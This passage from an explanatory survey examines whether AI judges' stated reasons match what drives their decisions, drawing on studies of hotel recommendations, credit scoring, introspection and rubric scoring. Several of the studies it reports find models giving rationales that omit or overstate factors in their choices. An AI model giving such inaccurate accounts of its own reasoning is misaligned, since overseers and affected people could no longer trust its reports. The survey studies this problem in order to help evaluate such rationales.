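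Morris and colleagues also fault experiments from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their own participants did so, while the rest used shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. If a researcher fits the wrong kind of model to someone's choices, an accurate report can look mistaken, and the same could happen with a language model's report.

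### Twelve models recommend a hotel

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) compared the reasons language models gave for their choices with the factors that affected those choices. The twelve models included GPT-4o mini, three Gemini models, four Claude models (among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) and small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B. In each trial, a model read a traveller's request and descriptions of five invented hotels, recommended one hotel, then gave its reason in one or two sentences.

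Baig and colleagues randomised seven attributes of each hotel independently, as well as its position in the list. Every hotel had four stars and was near the city centre, so neither could affect the choice. The requests came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability, and appeared in nine wordings. The design called for 3,024 trials per model, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting the data.

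Because the attributes were random, the effect of a high guest rating (its average marginal component effect) is the difference between how often the models recommended hotels with high and low ratings. Baig and colleagues calculated each factor's share of importance by dividing the gap between its best and worst levels by the sum of these gaps for all factors. The table gives the pooled results for the twelve models. A random choice would pick each hotel 20% of the time.

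| Factor | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 4.7 against 3.9 | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price per night | $249 against $129 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | Present against absent | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 2,100 against 45 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| List position | Fifth against first | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Ownership | Chain against independent | −1.8 | 2.0% |
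| Latest review | 3 days against 11 months old | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies to reviews | Present against absent | +0.1 | 0.1% |

Price was one of the factors, so the other effects can be converted into dollars. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night, and eco-certification about $46. Certification was worth more when the request came from the couple interested in sustainability ($65) than when it came from the family ($37), so the models adapted their weights to the traveller.

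To measure the stated weights, a program searched 35,223 reasons for keywords and counted how often each model mentioned each factor. The researchers then ranked the factors by mentions and by importance, and compared the two rankings for each model. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. With so few factors, a single correlation of 0.59 could be due to chance, but all twelve were positive.

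The models' reasons left out some factors that affected their choices. No more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned list position, although it accounted for 4.1% of the importance. For most models the omission was minor, because position hardly affected their choices. It mattered more for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, nearly as much as the models together favoured a cheap hotel over an expensive one.

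The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews. This omission is harder to assess because a high rating had a larger effect when it was based on more reviews. When a model cites a hotel's excellent rating, that reason may reflect both the rating and the number of reviews.

Brand showed the opposite pattern. One model mentioned brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand had only 2.0% of the importance across all twelve models. That model may have relied on brand more than the others did. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Chain ownership counted against a hotel when the couple asked, but made no detectable difference when the business traveller did. Every description also stated whether the hotel belonged to a chain, so a model that simply described its choice would often mention ownership.

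Asking for the reason before the choice changed the effects by at most 0.8 points. This suggests that writing the reasons first did not change how the models weighed the factors on average, though it may have changed individual choices.

The invented descriptions had no photographs or written reviews, so the effects could differ for real listings. Two of the three researchers work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources.

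### Protected attributes in credit decisions

A model's rationale can mislead by omitting an improper influence. It can also mislead by including one that hardly shows in the model's decisions, as *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) found with credit applications.

Weller and Barkett used the German Credit Dataset, which contains 1,000 historical cases with 20 attributes for each applicant. Anti-discrimination law may prevent a lender from using some of these, including age, sex and marital status, and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Five language models classified applicants as good or bad risks. Weller and Barkett fitted the same kind of regression to the bank's decisions and to each model's, and measured an attribute's weight as its share of the resulting coefficients.

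In the bank's decisions, foreign-worker status had a weight of 0.13, not far below the 0.17 for length of employment. The language models gave foreign-worker status an average weight of 0.11. When the researchers told the models which details the bank had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, the models put more weight on ordinary financial details. The average weight of the applicant's checking account, for instance, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the weight of foreign-worker status fell for four of the models and rose for none. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 0.15 to 0.03.

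The models also labelled how important each detail was. Claude labelled foreign-worker status "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett cite this as a divergence between Claude's stated reasoning and its behaviour. An auditor who relied on the labels would suspect Claude of more discrimination than is apparent in its decisions.

The mismatch is more or less serious depending on which fitted weight is compared with the label. Calling the attribute important would be clearly wrong if its weight were 0.03, but a weight of 0.15 is slightly above the bank's own. The estimates are also less certain for Claude than for some of the other models because it approved only 9% of the 600 applicants in the main analysis, which left about 55 approvals for estimating the effects of 20 details.

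The models also judged credit poorly. Their accuracy was between 44% and 54% on a set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a model can describe bad decisions accurately, and the fitted regressions predicted the models' decisions well. But a model that judged credit better might describe its decisions differently.

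### Random preferences that common sense cannot reveal

The hotel models' reasons could match their revealed weights through common sense alone, since anyone might guess that rating and price mattered most.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled out this kind of guessing by training models to have random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might therefore prefer low ceilings to high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

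To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices for each character and estimated the weights from those choices by regression. These learned weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where they had made no choices to use as a clue, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the original models answered the same questions without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

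In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report weights accurately. They gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. A third experiment tested whether the training also helped the models report preferences they already had. It used choices by 100 characters who had not appeared in that training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal.

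| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from training | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random, from training | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The third experiment most resembles ordinary judging, because a judge's weights usually come from its general training rather than from examples of one decision-maker's choices. But it lacks the main safeguard of the first two, because the models' existing preferences probably follow common sense, which could also help the models report them. Common sense cannot easily explain the improvement, since the training used random weights, but the models may just have learned to express their preferences better on a scale from −100 to 100. A useful control would be to test whether a different model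 could guess the same weights equally well.

Correlations like these also don't show that a model reports the sizes of its weights accurately. If it got every sign right but reported all the weights as the same size, its reports would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with weights drawn evenly from −100 to 100. An evaluator should therefore check the sizes separately.

Researchers also disagree about what accurate reports reveal. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a preference may also train it to describe that preference, and they do not claim that the models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but argue that accuracy alone cannot establish introspection in a strong sense. Strong introspection would require a model to represent its own internal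 states, not merely use them. A rationale can be faithful without meeting this standard if it describes the right factors. But if a model relies on a stored description of its preferences, later training might change the preferences without updating the description.

A model can also learn a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment with Qwen3 models. At one point in training, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the random weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained this 32-billion-parameter model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose almost as well but did not learn to report accurately, and the reports of two of them correlated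 negatively with their choices.

Where the network stores the preferences may explain the delay. Atkinson and colleagues found that the large model relied on earlier layers once its reports had become accurate. A 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing ability to put things into words to make use of it. (A later section discusses comparisons with a model's internal features.)

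*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on accurate self-reports could teach a model to produce them without using the state it was supposed to report. In Plunkett and colleagues' second experiment, the reports matched test weights that were random, so the models must have used something they had learned about each character. But the experiment doesn't establish that the reports and the choices relied on the same stored information.

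### What can distort the comparison

The hotel study compared importance with mention rates, which, like labels, do not show how much influence a model attributes to a factor. A judge that called the budget a minor concern in every rationale would have a mention rate of 100%, yet its description would be accurate if the budget's revealed weight were 10. An evaluator testing stated weights should ask the model for them, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

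Stated and revealed weights must also refer to the same attribute to be comparable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they rewarded in their ratings. It found a much closer match when it measured each attribute by how other participants perceived the AI models than when it used proxy measures. If an experimenter measured a proposal's clarity by its sentence length, a judge that truthfully said it valued clarity could appear to be wrong.

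An attribute's measured importance also depends on the range of values tested. Price had 33.8% of the importance in the hotel study partly because it ranged from $129 to $249. If the highest price had been $189 and the other effects had stayed the same, its share would have been about 27%. A stated weight of a quarter for price may therefore reflect a narrower range than the experimenter used, so prompts for weights should specify the range.

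Correlated attributes make the estimates less precise. If the other attributes predict a share $R_j^2$ of the variation in attribute $j$, the standard error of its weight is larger than it would be with independent attributes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - R_j^2}}$$

In a collection of real grant proposals, those from famous universities might also tend to have better budgets. If the correlation between the two attributes were 0.9, the standard errors of their weights would be about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated, and an evaluator would need more than five times as many proposals for the same precision. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a basic difficulty in learning preferences from choices, because the options usually differ in many ways at once and it is unclear which difference mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided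 the problem by creating every combination of attributes, but Weller and Barkett could not because they used real applicants.

Accurate predictions do not prove that the weights are right, because very different sets of weights can predict about equally well, especially when the predictors are correlated. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives an example in which graduate students' test scores, grades and selectivity of college were used to predict their teachers' later ratings of them. Giving the three predictors equal weight produced a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, which was better than weights estimated from half of the students and tested on the rest. An evaluator should therefore report the uncertainty of each weight as well as the overall fit.

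### From an average weight to a single score

Even a precise average weight may not explain a particular decision. Although the institution's average weight is 45, it cannot explain why the judge preferred one of two grant proposals from equally famous universities, so a rationale that leaves it out is correct.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, took this into account by estimating what each attribute contributed to each choice. They gave four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, pairs of options with four attributes graded low, medium or high. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. The model chose one option and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted the equation

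$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j d_j$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option and $d_j$ is its advantage on attribute $j$. The contribution of an attribute to one choice is $\beta_j d_j$, which is zero when the options are equal on it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fits nearly the same equation to the clinical choices of both language models and physicians.

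The equation predicted about 80% of new choices. The attribute the model named had the largest estimated contribution 61% of the time. A model could often match by chance, because at most three of the four attributes could favour the chosen option. If all the grades were equally likely, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would match roughly half the time. But no model could be expected to match every time, because the researchers used the largest contribution to the predicted choice, and about a fifth of the predictions were wrong.

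In many of the disagreements, the top two attributes contributed almost equally. In a separate comparison based on the model's actual choice, the attribute the model named differed from the one estimated to contribute most in 42% of the cases where the top two contributions were most similar, and in 11% of those where they were furthest apart. It would be harsh to call a rationale unfaithful for naming the second of two nearly equal factors.

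Freedman and Toni then examined 314 disagreements by removing one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated contribution changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the one the model had named. The regression was therefore better at identifying what mattered, but the models' answers were often at least partly right.

This approach still assumes that an attribute's effect does not depend on the others. Human experts often violate that assumption. In the late 1960s, Slovic asked two stockbrokers to rate stocks' growth potential from 11 factors (*Analyzing the Expert Judge*). Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the importance of one depended on the value of another.

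Hoffmann and colleagues found smaller interactions of this kind in Gemini's hiring scores. Among candidates who matched the project perfectly, those with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European men's names. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names, so among inexperienced candidates they scored slightly higher. Such differences cancelled out, leaving the average effect of the name close to zero. A rationale stating that the name made no difference would therefore match the average but be slightly wrong about many candidates.

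The weights also changed with the task. When Gemini ranked three candidates instead of scoring them separately, matching skills became by far the most important factor, and names and education gained weight. A model's account of how it scores candidates may therefore be wrong about how it ranks them.

In the grant example, the aims and the institution each have an average weight of 0.9 points. But for the proposal in the previous section, making the aims vague lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing the university's name lowered it by 0.9. A rationale that called the aims the main reason for that proposal's score would be correct, even though the aims aren't the main factor in the judge's scores overall.

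## Whether an overall score follows from its criterion scores

Many judges justify an overall score by listing scores for separate qualities. The grant judge might give a proposal 8 for its aims, 5 for its budget and 7 for its methods, and then 7 overall. The model can give that final 7 without calculating it from the three criterion scores, though an applicant would naturally assume it had.

A single proposal cannot show whether the overall score follows from the three criterion scores, because any overall score from 5 to 8 is a weighted average of those three under some set of weights. An evaluator needs many proposals to see whether one set of weights fits them all.

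### The share of variance explained

The check is a regression like those in the previous section, except that the predictors are the judge's own criterion scores and not attributes of the text. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the result schematic adherence. They first fit a weighted sum of the same form as before, then a second equation that adds squares and interactions. For judgment $i$, with criterion scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ and overall score $o_i$, the second equation is

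$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \sum_{j} \beta_{jj} f_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_{ij} f_{il} + \varepsilon_i$$

The interactions cover cases such as good style helping only a correct answer. For each equation, the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted overall score and $\bar{o}$ is the average one. A share of 1 means that the criterion scores determine the total exactly, and 0 means that they predict it no better than the average does. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two shares.

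Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and briefly justified each comparison. It then considered how to weigh the criteria for that question and gave an overall verdict. It gave all six judgments in a single reply, each on a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". The prompt's instructions were to use no other criteria, to keep the five separate and to choose a tie when in doubt.

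| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Schematic adherence ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Squared and interaction terms added less than 0.04 for every judge, so the low shares do not seem to come from judges combining the criteria in a slightly more complicated way. All four judges are old models, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

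### Reasons for a low share

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, attribute the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric. They convert it into a sensitivity of $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. This interpretation is too strong, because a judge that uses only its criteria can still have a low $R^2$.

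Noise lowers the share, and it does more damage when the scores cover a narrow range. Suppose the grant judge always averages its criterion scores with the same weights, but its total misses the result by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the weighted averages have variance $V$, then

$$R^2 = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the share is 0.90 for a mixed batch of proposals whose weighted averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It is 0.20 for a shortlist of similar proposals whose weighted averages have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The judge follows the same rule equally closely in both cases.

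Missing scores also add noise. When Feuer and colleagues could not extract a score from a reply, they recorded "no preference". This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but for 13–21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it judged without reasoning. If the failures were random and "no preference" were the average score, losing 15% of the criterion scores would reduce a share of 0.74 to about 0.63, so failures alone would not explain a share of 0.10.

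A third possibility is that the judge followed its instructions, which were to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. It might have given the most weight to correctness for a question about medicine and to style for a request for a poem. Fitting one set of weights to all 500 questions would count these differences in weighting as unexplained variance.

An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by averaging several runs of the same judgment, which reduces random error, and by fitting separate weights for each type of question, which accounts for deliberate changes in emphasis. If the share stays low after both steps, something other than the listed criteria probably affects the overall score.

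Feuer and colleagues also converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank the competing models over many comparisons. The criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in these ratings. They warn that such rankings look stable only because they hide the disorder in the individual judgments. But random errors would also produce this pattern, since they cancel out over hundreds of questions. Each set also contained only 10 to 12 models, and five predictors can easily fit so few ratings closely. A benchmark's ranking may still follow from its criteria even when a single verdict does not.

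### Halo effects and high shares

The share can be high because the criterion scores follow from the total. A judge that has already reached a 7 can produce scores for the aims, budget and methods that fit a 7. This can happen even when the model writes the criterion scores first, because it can form an overall impression before writing anything. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when a general impression of an item affects the scores for its separate qualities.

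Feuer and colleagues found a pattern that a halo effect would produce. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one. However, the correlations may partly reflect real differences in quality, because the answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and an incoherent answer is likely to be incorrect, incomplete and badly written. The prompt also linked two of the criteria by stating that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. And DeepSeek-R1-32B can hardly have adjusted its criterion scores to fit its verdicts, because those scores barely predicted the verdicts.

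A better test for a halo is to change one quality and check the scores for the others. If adding spelling mistakes to the grant proposal lowers the score for its budget, that score does not measure the budget alone. An evaluator can also ask for each criterion's score in a separate conversation. When Feuer and colleagues did this for correctness, conciseness and style, the scores changed dramatically, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. They conclude that scoring everything at once did not cause the failures they found. But the change in scores means that a criterion score can depend on what else the judge scores in the same reply.

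Even a share of 1 would not establish that the list of scores is a faithful explanation, because schematic adherence measures whether two parts of the judge's output agree, and an unmentioned factor can affect both. Suppose a famous university's name adds a point to the scores for aims, budget and methods, and a point to the total. The criterion scores still predict the total perfectly, but the list does not show that the name affected the scores.

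Correlated criteria also make it hard to tell which one affected the total. By the formula in the previous section, a correlation of 0.93 between two criteria makes the standard errors of their weights about 2.7 times as large as if the criteria were uncorrelated. A regression might then predict the total well without showing whether correctness or completeness affected it.

### Judges that agree on the parts but not the winner

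*JudgeProfile* (September 2026) reduces one source of halo effects by asking about each attribute separately. In the study, 21 judges chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In other calls, they decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. They compared each pair twice on every attribute, with the answers in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Because the calls were separate, a judge could not copy an earlier reply, though it could still form the same general impression each time.

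Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analyzed, compared with 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that favoured whichever answer came second. Including them lowers the 85.9% to 83.6%. In one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 the second, but all 19 considered the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply considered the first more insightful.

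The analysis covered a minority of comparisons, because it counted only those where both judges gave a definite reply that stayed the same when the order was swapped. When the judges disagreed on the winner, about 22% of comparisons met this condition. With a single reading, agreement fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. In another check, on matched pairs of answers, judges that read each question once agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time. So judges agree more about attributes than about winners only where their attribute judgments are stable.

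Agreement was also weaker on some of the attributes that best predicted the verdicts. Among all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed on 91.5% of harmfulness comparisons, but on only 66.0% of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy. Many disagreements about the winner may therefore be disagreements about which answer is right.

The researchers looked for cases in which two judges had stable views on at least 20 of the same attributes and conflicted on none of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Two judges could therefore give identical lists of criterion verdicts and reach opposite conclusions, so the list would not explain either conclusion without the judge's priorities.

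Different priorities are a natural explanation for the 14.5%, but some of it may have other causes. The judges could have differed on attributes for which one of them gave no consistent judgment. The analysis also used only the direction of each difference, so it would miss a case where one judge found an answer slightly clearer and another found it much clearer. The judges chose each winner only once, in one order, so position and chance could have affected the verdicts more than they affected the attribute comparisons.

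### What the fitted weights show

To estimate each judge's priorities, the researchers predicted its verdicts from its attribute judgments:

$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the first answer has more of attribute $k$, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the judge gave no stable reply. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, $b$ is a constant and $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$. The equation predicted about 82% of held-out verdicts.

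The weights are stable for each judge and differ between judges. Weights fitted to two halves of the data agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. An evaluator could use the weights to predict which of two judges will favour wordy answers more.

The fitted weights do not show how the model reached a verdict, and *JudgeProfile* does not claim that they do. The judge chose a winner without seeing its attribute judgments, so it cannot have added them up. Its own judgments were not especially informative either, since accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 82.0% when the researchers replaced them with the majority view of all the judges and refitted the weights.

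Individual weights are also hard to interpret when attributes overlap. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, but 11 of the 87 attributes related to correctness, including factual accuracy, logical validity and the correctness of each step. The regression can divide the influence of a correct answer among them, leaving each with a modest weight.

### Computing the total by a fixed rule

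An evaluator can avoid the question of whether the total follows from the criteria by taking the total out of the model's hands. The judge gives only the criterion scores, and a program combines them:

$$T = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the score for criterion $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The evidence-first protocol described earlier adds up its scores in a similar way. With weights of 0.5 for aims, 0.3 for budget and 0.2 for methods, the grant proposal's scores of 8, 5 and 7 give a total of 6.9. Anyone can check the sum, and the stated weights of the criteria are the real ones.

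The criterion scores still need explaining. Suppose that removing the university's name lowers the score for aims from 8 to 7 and the score for methods from 7 to 6, so the total falls from 6.9 to 6.2. Both totals are correctly calculated, but the name has influenced the result through two scores that appear to measure something else. An evaluator must therefore apply the tests from earlier sections, such as swapping labels and editing content, to each criterion score.

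Quotations help only partly. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews ways of marking law exams and argues that checking each answer against stated criteria is the easiest to audit. It recommends giving a verdict and a quoted passage for every criterion, but warns that "a quote shows the passage, not that the criterion is met". A quotation also doesn't show that the passage affected the verdict.

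A fixed sum can also penalize the same mistake twice. German examination law forbids examiners from penalizing a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. A program that adds up separate criterion scores would penalize that step unless the criteria accounted for the earlier decision. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on such errors.

The overall score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are three equally weighted criteria, the wrong answer wins two to one. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by rewarding one good recommendation several times.

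Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which is more important for the question. The model does this before anyone scores the answers, so it cannot adjust the weights to favour one of them. The method gives the more important criterion a fixed multiple of the other's weight, chosen by the designer, and finds the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons. If a correct answer counts twice as much as each of the other two features, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers about France tie. If it counts three times as much, the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues report that, on six collections of answer pairs, their weights matched human and benchmark preferences better than equal weights did.

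Where labelled examples exist, an evaluator can fit the weights to them. *JudgeProfile* did this for each of its 17 datasets, leaving the models and their attribute judgments unchanged. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with unusually predictable labels reduced the average gain from 5.49 to 3.99 percentage points. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting did better than fine-tuning the model for all four judges tested, but with all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of them.

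Reweighting improves agreement with the labels but does not make the judge's original verdicts easier to explain. It replaces them with new verdicts calculated from a known formula. The formula may also reveal preferences that would not show up in a written rationale. In one dataset, the reference labels favoured the more verbose answer 79% of the time, and in another only 27%.

Listing the criteria in the prompt is a weaker remedy. When the researchers gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes with the largest weights, all four agreed with the labels more often. But the original attribute judgments then predicted the judges' verdicts less well, by about 3 percentage points. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the attributes, how they combined them, or both.

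### Scores derived from justifications

All these methods need a list of criteria. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) derives both the criteria and the scores from a judge's own justifications. The judge reads two essays, chooses the better one, and lists the qualities that the winner has more of. Another model groups similar phrases from thousands of comparisons into shared qualities, such as vocabulary or organization. A statistical model then scores every essay on every quality.

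Two equations link these scores to the judge's output. If $\Delta_k$ is the first essay's score on quality $k$ minus the second's, then

$$\Pr(\text{first essay wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \Delta_k + \beta\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the judge's preference for whichever essay comes first. The probability that the judge cites quality $k$ in its justification is

$$\Pr(k \text{ cited}) = \sigma(\pm\Delta_k + \gamma_k)$$

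with a plus sign if the first essay won and a minus sign if the second did. The constant $\gamma_k$ represents how readily the judge cites that quality in general. The program chooses the scores that make the observed verdicts and citations most likely, and an essay's total is the sum of its scores.

Arnaudo and colleagues tried this with four judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on two collections of 100 student essays. Each judge made 2,000 comparisons per collection. Ranking the essays by total score gave an order close to that of human markers, with rank correlations of 0.89–0.92 for essays by learners of English and 0.77–0.86 for argumentative essays. A wider spread of scores on a quality indicates that the judge separates essays more strongly on that quality. For the argumentative essays, the spread was similar across the four judges for control of the thesis (0.94–1.01)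 but differed widely for control of sentences (0.82–2.11).

The equations divide every total exactly into named parts, but they would do so in the same way if the judge had decided on some other basis. The judges also gave their verdicts before their reasons, with reasoning turned off, so the justifications were post hoc. And because a judge could cite only qualities on which the winner was better, it could not record, for example, that the loser had a richer vocabulary. This could create a halo effect in the scores, since an essay that often wins is credited with many qualities.

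Arnaudo and colleagues compared their predictions of which qualities a judge would cite in its justifications with predictions based only on how often it cited each quality. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (perfect prediction), the fitted scores achieved 0.03–0.23, compared with 0.72–0.85 for predicting the winner. The citations therefore vary with the essays, but much of what a judge cites is either habit or something the scores do not capture. To find out whether "organization" contributed to an essay's total, an evaluator would have to reorganize the essay and run the comparisons again.

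## Attributing a score to parts of the input or to internal features

The tests so far start from something a judge states, such as a reason, a weight or a list of criterion scores. An attribution instead divides the score among the parts of the input, or among features inside the model, without using the rationale. An evaluator can then check whether the rationale cites the parts with the largest shares.

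### What to attribute

An attribution divides a number among parts of the input or internal features, so the evaluator must first choose which number to divide. It could be the probability of the printed digit, the expected score, or a comparison between two digits, such as the logarithm of $p(7)/p(6)$.

These can give different answers. Suppose the grant proposal's probabilities for scores of 6, 7 and 8 are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and an evaluator deletes single sentences from it. Deleting a sentence about a successful pilot study changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Deleting an admission that one supplier's quote is missing changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows each sentence's contribution, the value with the sentence minus the value without it.

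| Sentence | Probability of 7 | Expected score | $\log p(7)/p(6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | 0 | +0.4 | +0.69 |
| Missing quote | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.51 |

In the first column, only the missing quote mattered, and it supported the printed score. In the second, the pilot study raised the score and the missing quote lowered it, which is how most readers would understand the two sentences. In the third, both sentences favour a 7 over a 6, because the missing quote moved probability from 8 to 7 without changing the probability of a 6. The expected score suits a rationale that lists strengths and weaknesses, while a comparison of digits suits one that explains why the proposal got a 7 and not a 6.

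Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced attributions for language models that explain why a model predicted one word instead of another. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly determines the grammar. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" got the credit, and for "barking" instead of "walking", "stop" did. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses the same kind of comparison with six attribution methods. If a model judge gives a score of 7, an ordinary attribution might credit the instruction to answer with a number, which makes every digit more likely. Asking why it chose 7 instead of 6 largely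 cancels out that effect.

Even for a single token, the choice of scale affects the attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied a gradient method, described below, to a small model's answers to 120 questions. It attributed each token's probability, log-probability and logit (the raw value from which the model computes the probability) to the words of the prompt. The three resulting rankings of those words correlated with one another at only 0.47–0.62.

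The evaluator must also decide which text can receive credit. A judge that writes its reasons first predicts the score from those reasons as well as from the prompt. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. He warns against concluding from this that the prompt hardly mattered, a mistake he calls the self-attribution fallacy. If most of the credit for a score of 7 goes to the judge's phrase "the budget is thin", the evaluator still doesn't know what in the proposal led the judge to write it.

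Nguyen's remedy is to hold the generated text fixed and divide the credit among only the words of the prompt. For a judge, this would leave out any influence the prompt has on the score through the judge's reasons. To include that influence, the evaluator has to change the proposal and let the judge write new reasons before it scores again.

### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest method is to delete part of the input and record the change in the expected score, as in the table above. The contribution of part $i$ is $E(x) - E(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that part. This is the measure used earlier for edits, except that it keeps its sign.

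Many reward models output a single number instead of a distribution over digits, so there is no need to choose a target. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the deletion formula to such a model, replacing each token in turn with a meaningless padding token. It uses the results to divide the reward among the tokens that contributed to it, so that training can reward the useful ones more.

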